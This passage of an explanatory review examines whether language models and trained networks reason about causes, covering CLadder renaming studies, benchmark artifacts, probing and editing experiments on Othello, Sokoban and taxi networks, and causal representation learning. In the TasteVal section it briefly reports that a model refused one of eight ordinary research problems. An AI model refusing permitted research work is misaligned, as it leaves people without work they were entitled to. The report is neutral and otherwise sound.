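Yu and Zhou measured how much familiar variable names help. They replaced the names in CLadder's stories with X₁, X₂ and so on, and tested 14 models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral, Phi and Hermes families on both versions. On questions about interventions, average accuracy fell from 61.8% to 54.2% for the five small models and from 64.2% to 57.5% for the nine large ones. The effect varied by subject, with accuracy falling by 21 points on stories about vaccines and 12 on stories about smoking, but rising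 by 9 on stories about water. This is good evidence that these models were using information about vaccines and smoking from their training data.

The drop in accuracy after renaming is weaker evidence that the models can't reason about causes. They had to answer in a single word without reasoning first, and they were not far above chance even with the original names. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, lost only 3.2 points. After seeing five solved examples, Qwen2.5-14B got 72.2% of the renamed questions right, which was higher than its score on the original questions without examples.

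The renaming also damaged some questions. One is now about whether "X₂ coffee" will increase the chance of "ringing X₁". In the freckles item as printed, X₃ replaces "freckles", but the final question is about X₂, which stands for "treatment". Yu and Zhou say that the changes preserve the causal graph, but the three items they print don't describe a graph, and a reader would need the original names to guess it.

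They found larger drops on two other benchmarks, averaging about 30 points on CRASS and 18 on e-CARE for the large models. But these benchmarks test everyday knowledge, and Yu and Zhou replaced every noun in the questions with a symbol. Nobody can tell whether X₁ would have broken if it had fallen on X₂ without knowing what X₁ and X₂ are.

A newer model can answer causal questions without meaningful names. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 several versions of CLadder and let it reason before answering. It got 94.7% right on newly generated questions with ordinary stories, 94.1% on questions with nonsense words, and 95.2% on questions whose causal relations contradict common sense. A model that only repeated causal facts from its training text would do badly on that last group.

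### Patterns left by the question generator

Clarke and colleagues nevertheless doubt that GPT-5.5 is reasoning about causes. A program generates CLadder's questions, so they contain patterns that have nothing to do with causation. A model can answer many questions about the average effect of an action by comparing the first two percentages in the text and checking whether the question uses "increase" or "decrease". CLadder has been public since 2023, so newer models have probably trained on examples of it. Newly generated questions don't solve this problem, because they contain the same patterns.

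To see how well such patterns predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on features such as the length of the question, a few of its percentages and the presence of words like "overall". It got 87% of the answers right. They also trained four language models on CLadder questions. The models' accuracy was between 52% and 64% before training, and after 16,000 examples even the smallest, with 3 billion parameters, was above 94%.

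Deleting the description of the causal graph from the questions lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Removing some or all of the percentages made the answers impossible to calculate, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 was also oddly sensitive to single words. It answered one question correctly every time, but was almost always wrong once "hard" was deleted from "hard-working".

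These are serious problems for CLadder, but some of the results have innocent explanations. About a quarter of the questions are only about what one would observe, and need no graph. For others, a reader could guess the graph from the story, as most people could for smoking, tar and cancer. It is also reasonable for a model to rely on general knowledge when it has to answer yes or no to a question with numbers missing.

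The scores for different types of question also fit badly with the idea that GPT-5.5 succeeds through the patterns the random forest found:

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, direct answer | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an action | 97% | 96% | 99.6% |
| Two causes of a common effect | 100% | 57% | 95% |
| How to adjust for a confounder | 62% | 82% | 92% |
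| Counterfactuals without chance | 49% | 70% | 94% |
| All types | 87% | 81% | 95% |

The second row covers cases like A → C ← B, where A and B may seem related among cases selected for C although neither affects the other. CLadder's answer here is always that there is no effect, so the wording of the question determines whether to say yes or no. A model that had learned the patterns in how CLadder generates questions should find these the easiest, but GPT-5.5 barely beats chance on them unless it is allowed to reason. On the counterfactuals, the random forest does no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning gets 94%. The simplest explanation for these two rows is that GPT-5.5 works out many of the answers, though on the counterfactuals it may have picked up subtler patterns that the forest's features don't capture.

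The most puzzling result is on CounterBench, an independent test of counterfactual reasoning that uses abstract names. Every OpenAI model that Clarke and colleagues tried, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that success on CLadder doesn't generalise.

That may be right, but it is strange for GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do equally badly at anything that depends on reasoning. Ambiguity in the questions could produce the same result. For example, if all we know is that A causes B, we can't tell whether B would have happened without A, since B may have other causes. If only one reading is scored as correct, models that answer according to another will lose marks. It would be worth having people answer a sample of the questions before concluding much from the scores.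 OpenAI has since released a newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

Other researchers have tried to design benchmarks that prevent leakage. Clarke and colleagues describe CausalARC, a 2025 benchmark by Jacqueline Maasch and colleagues, who were worried about leakage partly because OpenAI's o4-mini had produced CLadder-style output unprompted. CausalARC samples its reasoning tasks at random from causal world models so that models can't memorise the answers. But CLadder's questions were randomly generated too, so a test like this also needs a check with a simple classifier. Clarke and colleagues recommend that every public benchmark either undergo such a check or keep its generator secret.

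In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) test whether models answer causal questions by matching patterns. They wrote pairs of similar questions with opposite answers. In one pair, the first question is whether a rise in umbrella sales causes traffic jams during the monsoon season (no), and the second is whether the monsoon season causes both (yes). They put one question from each pair in the training data and the other in the test, so a model that copies the answer from the most similar question it has seen will be wrong. They reversed the answers in other pairs so that a model can't learn that one form of question always gets a no. For example, practising typing does improve typing speed during the city's budget week, but budget week causes neither the practice nor the improvement.

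They tested only Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, after different kinds of training:

| Training | Common cause | Chain | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 61% | 63% |
| Answers only | 52% | 64% | 66% |
| Reasoning steps and answers | 89% | 69% | 86% |
| Reasoning steps, gradually dropped from training | 90% | 76% | 85% |

In CausalFlip, training on answers alone hardly helped, while training on the reasoning helped a lot. Adding irrelevant sentences before the reasoning steps lowered the score of the model trained on full reasoning by 16 points on average, and that of the model trained with gradually dropped steps by 9. This is useful evidence about how to train a small model. But CausalFlip doesn't separate reasoning from recall, because a model trained on text about monsoons can recall that umbrellas don't cause traffic jams. Its results also can't be used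 to judge what much larger models can do.

### Checking for memorised graphs

Sometimes a model must propose a whole causal graph. KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026), in *DMCD*, had GPT-5.2 draft graphs from descriptions of the variables, then revise them after statistical tests on the data. The correct graphs were already in published papers, so the model might simply have remembered them.

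KaPatel and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in several ways. GPT-5.2 couldn't complete distinctive sentences from the papers or name the paper that a set of variables came from. This is fairly weak evidence against memorisation, because a model can use something it can't quote. A better check used a simulated chemical plant with 33 variables, which the published graph labels only as X₁ to X₃₃. When the model received just those names, the F1 score of its graphs fell from 0.21 to 0.07. If it had memorised the published graph, the names should have been enough for it to reproduce the graph.

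For a dataset of six weather and ecosystem variables, the researchers did the reverse, replacing the informative names with neutral ones and rewording the descriptions to keep their meaning but make the link to the paper harder to spot. The score rose from 0.75 to 0.79. Scores also stayed high on most of the datasets about computer systems, although on one the score dropped from 0.61 to 0.49.

So GPT-5.2 was probably not reciting the published graphs. It could still have been using facts from its training data, such as that sunlight warms the air, and Zečević and colleagues would call that parroting. But the model had to pick out the relevant facts from reworded descriptions and combine them into a single graph. People who know a subject do much the same when they sketch a causal graph before looking at the data. The method's low score on the chemical plant also suggests that it depends heavily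 on people having written about the subject.

### Choosing experiments

A model could do well on all these tests and still act on correlations. Tests that require it to choose experiments come closer to measuring how it acts. Language models did poorly on the two benchmarks described earlier that ask them to discover an unfamiliar mechanism by experiment. The best recent results come from machine learning, a field familiar to the models.

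*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, another model (always Claude Opus 4.8) writes the code, runs it and reports the results, and the first model decides what to try next. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same limits and without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments.

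The main measure is how much computing time a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the best expert attempt takes 40 hours and a model reaches the same score in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight problems, so its result covers the other seven. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. GPT-4 was 0.03 times as efficient as the best expert attempt.

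A good score here requires some causal knowledge, because every experiment changes how a system is trained and the researcher has to predict which changes will improve it. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the problems from scratch and kept them secret, so no model can have read the answers. The result of an experiment depends on what the change does, so there is no ambiguity about what the examiner wanted, as there can be with a yes-or-no question.

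They also tested prediction on its own, using 1,173 experiments from these runs. A model read the description of an experiment, along with the earlier experiments and their scores, and predicted the new score. The model had to predict the effect of an intervention without being told the result. Guessing that the score will not change gives an average error of 0.61, measured relative to how much scores had been moving. Random variation in training makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models' average error is about halfway between the two.

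So much of Opus 5.5's advantage could come from trying sensible things in a sensible order. It probably doesn't come from knowing in advance what will work. The problems reward a high score, which a researcher can often raise without finding out why a change helped. Jaffe and Sherburn found no new kind of component in 540 final submissions by models, most of which tuned or combined known methods. None of the human submissions contained one either.

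The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was due to chance. If two identical training runs can differ by half a point through luck, an improvement of 0.3 from a single run may not be an effect of the change. The strongest human researchers measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any smaller gain from a single run. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. The models did well despite this weakness in a basic part of causal reasoning.

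More time to think may help with such habits. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions beforehand and listed the results that would make it abandon an idea. Its efficiency rose by 38%, but the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no improvement.

The models also had immediate and reliable feedback, which much research lacks. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Opus 5.0, and its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores.

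TasteVal also gives the model its problem. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another on an estimated 77%. Part of the gap between the model and the researchers may reflect preference, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which one researchers would learn more from.

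## Whether trained networks contain and use causal models

An AI that chooses good experiments might contain a causal model or a large collection of rules of thumb that happen to work. Test scores rarely show which, so some researchers look inside the network. They mostly study small networks trained on games, maps or simulated physics, because they know exactly what a correct model of these would contain.

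### Reading and editing activations

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Suppose a network takes a description of the man's day and predicts whether he will buy an ice cream. To find out whether it tracks the weather, researchers record its activations on many days and train a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict from them alone whether each day was sunny. If the probe predicts correctly on days it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the weather.

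The network may not use that information. To check, the researchers keep the input the same, change the activations until the probe's reading switches from dull to sunny, and let the network finish its calculation. If the network uses the weather correctly, its forecast should rise from 0.1 to 0.6. Editing its record of the man's clothes in the same way should not change the forecast, because his clothes have no effect once the weather is fixed.

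A big enough change to the activations might alter the forecast regardless of what those activations represent, so the edits need controls. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which studies networks that learn the structure of a graph from their prompts, compares its edits with a random change of the same size and with a change calculated from shuffled labels.

A causal model must represent both the current state of the world, such as whether the ice cream has melted, and what changes that state, such as a power cut. Richens and colleagues use "world model" only for something that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, but many studies of network internals also use the term for a record of the current state.

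### A network that keeps track of an Othello board

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. The researchers trained a small language model on 20 million random legal games, written as lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It wasn't just repeating memorised games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they retrained it after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

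They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. These are the lowest error rates in any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

One objection is that the probe may be calculating the board itself. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work it out from a record of the moves. Richens and colleagues note that it can be unclear whether a world model is in the network, the probe or both. The untrained network helps answer this objection because its activations also preserve some information about the moves, yet the two-layer probe still gets a quarter of the squares wrong. Training must therefore have added most of what the probe reads.

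The linear probe, which can only add up activations with fixed weights, did badly because it was trained to classify discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear probe works well on the same network if it is trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's.

Li and colleagues then edited one square at a time. They had to repeat each edit in several layers, because later layers partly restored the original board from information the first edit hadn't reached. They tested 1,000 positions that could occur in a game and 1,000 that could not. They compared the N legal moves on each altered board with the network's top N predictions, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed as errors. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors for possible positions and 0.06 for impossible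 ones. Without the edit, its predictions averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors on the same altered boards.

The network can't have memorised what to do in positions that never occur, so it must combine the squares in a way that closely matches the rules. This is good evidence that it contains and uses a model of the board. But the edits tested only how the board determines the legal moves. They did not separately test how the network updates the board after a move, which is the part that would predict the effects of actions.

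In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Yehezkel Rohekar and colleagues gave random games to a network trained on real ones. They then tried to derive a causal graph from its attention, the mechanism that controls how much each earlier move influences a prediction. The network was more likely to make legal moves when this graph was clear. However, an unfamiliar game could both make the graph unclear and cause illegal moves, so the correlation doesn't show that the network relies on the graph to make legal moves.

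### Whether the test is circular

Richens and colleagues object that editing experiments risk circular reasoning. An agent that responds correctly when someone edits its world model is in effect doing well under interventions, and Richens and Everitt had already proved that doing well under enough interventions requires a causal model. Assuming that the agent will respond consistently to edits therefore means assuming that it has a causal model, which is what the experiments are meant to show.

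The objection would be decisive against a general proof that started from this assumption. It is much weaker against Li and colleagues, who measured how the network responded to their edits. The edits could have had no effect or made the network produce nonsense, and then they would have had no evidence of a model.

Researchers still choose which variable to look for and what counts as a correct response. A network may contain many patterns that correlate with a square's colour, and a probe can find one that the network doesn't use. A successful edit shows that the pattern works like a record of the square in the cases tested. Because the edit changes only the network's record of the board, it doesn't show that the network would still work if the rules of Othello changed.

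### Plans in an agent trained without a model

The Othello network only predicts moves, and nothing happens to it if they are bad. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that acts, playing Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The agent learned from rewards and has no built-in world model.

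For each square, the researchers trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if at all, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 activations for its square. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board. Together, their predictions look like a plan, with arrows leading from boxes to targets.

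The plan seems to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some examples, the agent first plans an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the readings predicted its later actions better. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the time these plans became readable.

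To test whether the agent follows its plans, the researchers built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. In half the levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in the other half they were for a box. The agent normally chooses the short route. The researchers edited its activations to mark the squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and added an arrow towards the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size using probes with random weights.

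| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Random control | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Random control | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits used as controls often worked too, and their success rates varied greatly from one random probe to another. But the real edits worked much more often, so the agent contains plans and uses them.

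The arrows predict what the agent will do and where the boxes will go as a result, but they don't represent the general rule for what happens when the agent pushes a box, so the plan isn't quite a causal model. The agent must have some way of telling that a route is blocked, and Bush and colleagues give examples of it doing so, but they did not find and edit the part of the network responsible. The agent also adjusts its plans when walls appear or disappear partway through a level, which is some evidence that it behaves as a system with causal knowledge would.

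### Networks trained on known causal models

The rules of Othello and Sokoban never change, so a network can learn them once. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) gave a network many different causal models to learn. Butkus (2025) explains in a thread about the work that ten weights define each model and each weight has three possible values. This gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 models.

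The network learned to predict text in an artificial language. Some strings in the text gave noisy results of interventions on a particular model, and the rest gave answers to counterfactual questions about a model. For some models, the researchers left out the counterfactual strings, then asked the network counterfactual questions about those models.

All the models were linear, with bell-curve noise. A simple example is Y = X + U, where U is the unobserved noise. If X was 1 and Y was 3, then U must have been 2, so Y would have been 2 if X had been 0. To answer such questions about a model it has seen only in experiments, the network has to work out the model's weights from the strings about experiments, and learn the method for calculating counterfactuals from the strings about counterfactuals in other models. Butkus and Kriegeskorte found that the network could do this.

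They also read the weights from the network's activations and edited them, and its answers changed in predictable ways. This goes beyond the Othello experiment, which changed the state of the world by changing a square, because editing a weight changes how one variable affects another. Setting a weight to zero removes an arrow from the causal graph. The result is therefore some of the most direct evidence that a trained network can contain and use a causal model.

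Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that statistical prediction may be enough to produce internal causal models. But their training text included many experimental results, so their finding is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem and with a cautious version of Pearl's view. The counterfactuals were also unusually easy to determine. In a linear model without hidden confounders, the effects of interventions determine the weights, and the weights determine the counterfactuals. The network could learn from other models' strings that every model had this form, but real data aren't guaranteed to come from such a model.

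*Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) tested whether language models can answer counterfactual questions from examples in their prompts. They could, and their performance depended mainly on the variety of the training data, the attention mechanism and the number of layers. This result concerns the models' behaviour, so it doesn't show how they compute their answers.

Sometimes the text doesn't mention the relevant cause, just as the records of shorts and ice creams don't mention the sun. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports that small networks can accumulate evidence about such hidden causes, using the same mechanism across contexts.

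Learning to predict well can also lead a network to rely on variables that aren't causes. If a text mentions the ice cream before the weather, the best prediction of the weather uses the ice cream, even though the ice cream is an effect of the weather. *CausalNTP* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that ordinary next-word training doesn't make a network rely only on a variable's direct causes. Putting causes first in the training text doesn't solve this, because the network then performs worse on text with a different order. The paper proposes an extra training objective, and the simplest network that meets it uses only the direct causes.

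*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It extracts a causal graph from a trained network by calculating how sensitive each prediction is to each input, and finds that these sensitivities correlate strongly with how much the predictions change when researchers change one input at a time. But both methods measure how the network's predictions depend on its inputs. The ice-cream forecaster that relies on shorts would pass this check, since changing the shorts input does change its forecast. Only a comparison with the true causal graph can show whether the network has learned the right one.

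### A taxi network with an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, are the best-known sceptics. They trained networks on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-west. Some networks learned from shortest routes, others from shortest routes on a map with slightly altered distances, and others from random routes. The networks almost always predicted a legal turn, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

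However, legal moves are weak evidence of a good model of the game. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes legal moves more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore proposed two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The distinction test checks whether the network identifies continuations that are legal in one situation but not in another. They also replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones to simulate detours.

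| Trained on | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid trips with 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest routes, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Perfect score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the routes from the best network, which was trained on random wandering. The map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. When they instead added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real street map.

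This attempt to recover a model from behaviour failed for a network that gave good directions. But Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026) later examined the same network's internals and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's current position correctly at least 90% of the time.

To check that the network used this information, they picked pairs of intersections that were both one move from the destination but in different directions. When they changed the taxi's recorded position from one to the other, the network chose the right move for the new position in 93% of cases. It chose that move in 8% of cases when they inserted random intersections instead, and never without an edit.

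They also tested whether the network represents streets. They inserted an intersection into its activations, gave the network a move such as "north", and watched which intersection became more active next. The top-ranked intersection was correct for 76.6% of streets, and the correct one was in the top five for 93.3%. So the network represents both where the taxi is and where each move leads, and this is a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense.

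If the map is right, something else must cause the bad routes. Beckmann and colleagues found that the network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation. On long trips of a kind rare in training, the signal for the taxi's position becomes weak, and noise can make the wrong intersection more active. The network then picks a turn that would be legal at that intersection. They also inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, where both routes in a pair end at the same intersection. The activations showed the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test.

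Strengthening the network's representation of the taxi's correct position after every move raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports the explanation, but much of the compression failure remains, and the repair requires already knowing where the taxi is.

Richens and colleagues anticipated cases like this. They point out that an agent may learn a good model but plan badly with it, so probing reveals knowledge that their own method would miss. An observer can therefore fail to recover a model from behaviour even when the network contains and uses one.

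Beckmann and colleagues' defence doesn't extend to the networks trained on shortest routes. Only 12.7% of intersections in one network's map and 17.1% in the other's met the same standard, so these maps really were poor. One likely reason is that a driver who always takes the shortest route never shows what happens after a wrong turn, while random wandering amounts to a long series of experiments. Ghosh found the same benefit from randomness in recorded demonstrations.

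The Othello networks showed a similar pattern. When Vafa and colleagues forced them to make unexpected moves, the one trained on random games still played almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. But the random datasets were also larger in both studies, with 20 million random Othello games compared with about 140,000 championship games, and 91 million random taxi routes compared with 31 million and 2.9 million in the two datasets of shortest routes. Size probably isn't the whole explanation, since the network trained on 31 million shortest routes did no better than the one trained on 2.9 million.

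### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which predicted their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, a force that also acts on falling apples and rockets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law of gravity in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained the network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

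Their test was how the network learned a related task. A system that had already learned about gravity should need only a few examples to start predicting forces. They gave the network 1% of the true forces in our solar system and trained it further, but its predictions of the rest were poor. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. Newton's law is

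F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't even contain the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the program to Newton's law every time.

So the network did not behave as a system with causal knowledge would when its task changed. It may still have contained something useful that further training failed to exploit. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a more basic problem with the same network. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. It had learned this only partly, and without accurate distances it had little chance of finding a law based on them.

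Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary numerical coordinates, with some noise added to make them more robust. They then varied how many past positions each network could see, and used linear probes to look for forces and for the dimensions of the ellipse:

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given only a planet's current and previous positions almost has to compute the gravitational force to predict the next one. If the planet moved in a straight line at a constant speed, its next position would be 2 × (current position) − (previous position). The only correction needed is roughly the acceleration due to gravity times the square of the time step. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

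These probes show what information the networks contain, but Liu and colleagues did not edit that information to check whether the networks use it. Their results still pose a problem for the selection argument, because the networks with long histories predicted orbits more accurately. Fitting an ellipse averages out the noise in many observations, while errors in a force calculated from two positions build up. A process that selected only for accurate forecasts would therefore favour the networks that fit ellipses. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based networks to do better in situations unlike any in training, such as a planet knocked off course, but they did not test this.

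## Causal representation learning: recovering causal variables from raw data

Causal representation learning is the attempt to train systems to find causal variables in raw data, along with the causal relations between them. A camera on an ice-cream stall, for example, records only pixels, and nothing in the recording marks out the sun, the queue and the melting tubs as things that can affect one another. The system has to find these variables for itself, whereas researchers who look inside a network for the squares of an Othello board already know that the board has squares.

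Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, set out the problem. Hidden causal variables z₁ to zₙ produce an observation x, such as an image, through an unknown function g:

x = g(z₁, …, zₙ)

The system receives only x and has to find the variables, their causal graph and their mechanisms. A variable's mechanism is the rule that sets its value from its direct causes and chance. Most work on causality skips finding the variables and starts from a table with one column per variable, so whoever chose the columns has already supplied a good deal of knowledge.

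The usual tool is an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns the list back into an image. The networks are trained to make the rebuilt images match the originals, and the numbers in the list are the learned variables.

The right list of variables depends on the task and on which changes the system can observe. Schölkopf and colleagues mention that a fork and a knife tend to appear together, although we might want a separate variable for each. A system that had only observed them side by side would have little basis for separating them.

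### Independent mechanisms and sparse changes

Schölkopf and colleagues propose using the principle of independent causal mechanisms to recognise good variables. Under this principle, changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, and knowing one provides no information about the others. For example, you can't infer what someone in a town wears on sunny days from how often the sun shines there.

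They derive from this the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that small changes in conditions usually affect only a few mechanisms. The man in shorts and his cousin in the gloomy town are an example. We can describe their weather and clothes in the causal direction, from sun to shorts, or in reverse:

| Description | Probability | Man's town | Cousin's town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Sun | 0.50 | 0.10 |
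| Causal | Shorts on a sunny day | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Causal | Shorts on a dull day | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reversed | Shorts | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Reversed | Sun on a day in shorts | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Reversed | Sun on a day in trousers | 0.20 | 0.03 |

One number differs between the towns in the causal description, and all three differ in the reversed one.

A system that doesn't know the variables can use the hypothesis to find them, by looking for a description in which few things change. When a finger pushes a cube off a table, thousands of pixels change, but only the positions of the finger and the cube matter. When someone switches on a lamp, every pixel may change, although only one variable has changed.

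Whether a change is sparse also depends on the choice of variables. A storm hides the sun, raises the wind and empties the beach, but this counts as a single change only if the storm is one of the variables.

### Why images alone are not enough

Suppose two independent quantities, sunshine z₁ and wind z₂, determine how a beach looks in photographs. Each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A system that tries to describe the photographs by two independent numbers could find z₁ and z₂, but it could equally well find

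a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The numbers a and b are z₁ and z₂ after a rotation of 45 degrees. The joint probability density of z₁ and z₂ is (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on z₁² + z₂². Since a² + b² = z₁² + z₂², a and b have the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂ and are also independent. A decoder can recover the sunshine as (a − b)/√2 and the wind as (a + b)/√2, then produce the same photographs, so both descriptions fit any number of photographs equally well.

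The difference appears when the sunshine or the wind changes. If the sunshine stays at 1 and the wind drops from 1 to 0, a falls from 1.41 to 0.71 and b falls from 0 to −0.71. Changing only the wind alters both learned variables, so neither corresponds to anything a person could change on its own.

Rotation is an old problem in statistics. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains how independent component analysis solves it when g is linear, meaning each measurement is a weighted sum of the hidden variables. The solution requires hidden variables that don't follow bell curves. For instance, if sunshine and wind are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, their possible combinations fill a square. Plotted by a and b, the same combinations fill a diamond. At the tip of the diamond, where a is as large as possible, b has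 to be zero. So a and b are not independent, and the system can rule them out.

This solution fails when g is nonlinear, as it is for a camera. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if g can be any function. The idea goes back to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. For any two pixels, we can rank the brightness of the second in each photograph among all photographs where the first has the same brightness. This rank is equally likely to be anywhere from bottom to top, whatever the first pixel's value, so it is independent of the first pixel. A single pixel would therefore pass as a hidden variable if independence were the only test.

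Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a similar result for disentanglement, which aims for learned variables that each follow a single real factor. Their proof extends the rotation to variables of any continuous distribution. It converts each variable to its percentile, converts the percentile to the matching point on a bell curve, rotates, and then reverses the first two steps. Here is the result for sunshine and wind expressed as percentiles:

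| Scene | Sunshine | Wind | First learned variable | Second learned variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| After the wind drops | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the real factors. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. When they reused settings that had worked on a different dataset and by a different measure, the results matched or beat a random choice in only 54.9% of trials.

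### What "identified up to" means

Even with extra information, a system can't discover that people call one of its variables "wind" or measure it in knots. The best guarantee is therefore that it recovers the variables up to reordering and rescaling. For the beach, this means that

first learned variable = h₁(z₂) and second learned variable = h₂(z₁)

where h₁ and h₂ are unknown invertible functions. "Rescaling" is a loose word here, since these functions can also stretch some parts of the scale more than others. The rotated variables a and b don't have this form, because each depends on both z₁ and z₂.

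*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a row of dominoes. One model records whether each stone is standing, counting from the front. Another records whether each stone has fallen, counting from the back. Both make the same predictions about what happens when someone knocks over any stone, so it doesn't matter which one a system learns. A person who wants to use the model must still work out which variable represents which stone.

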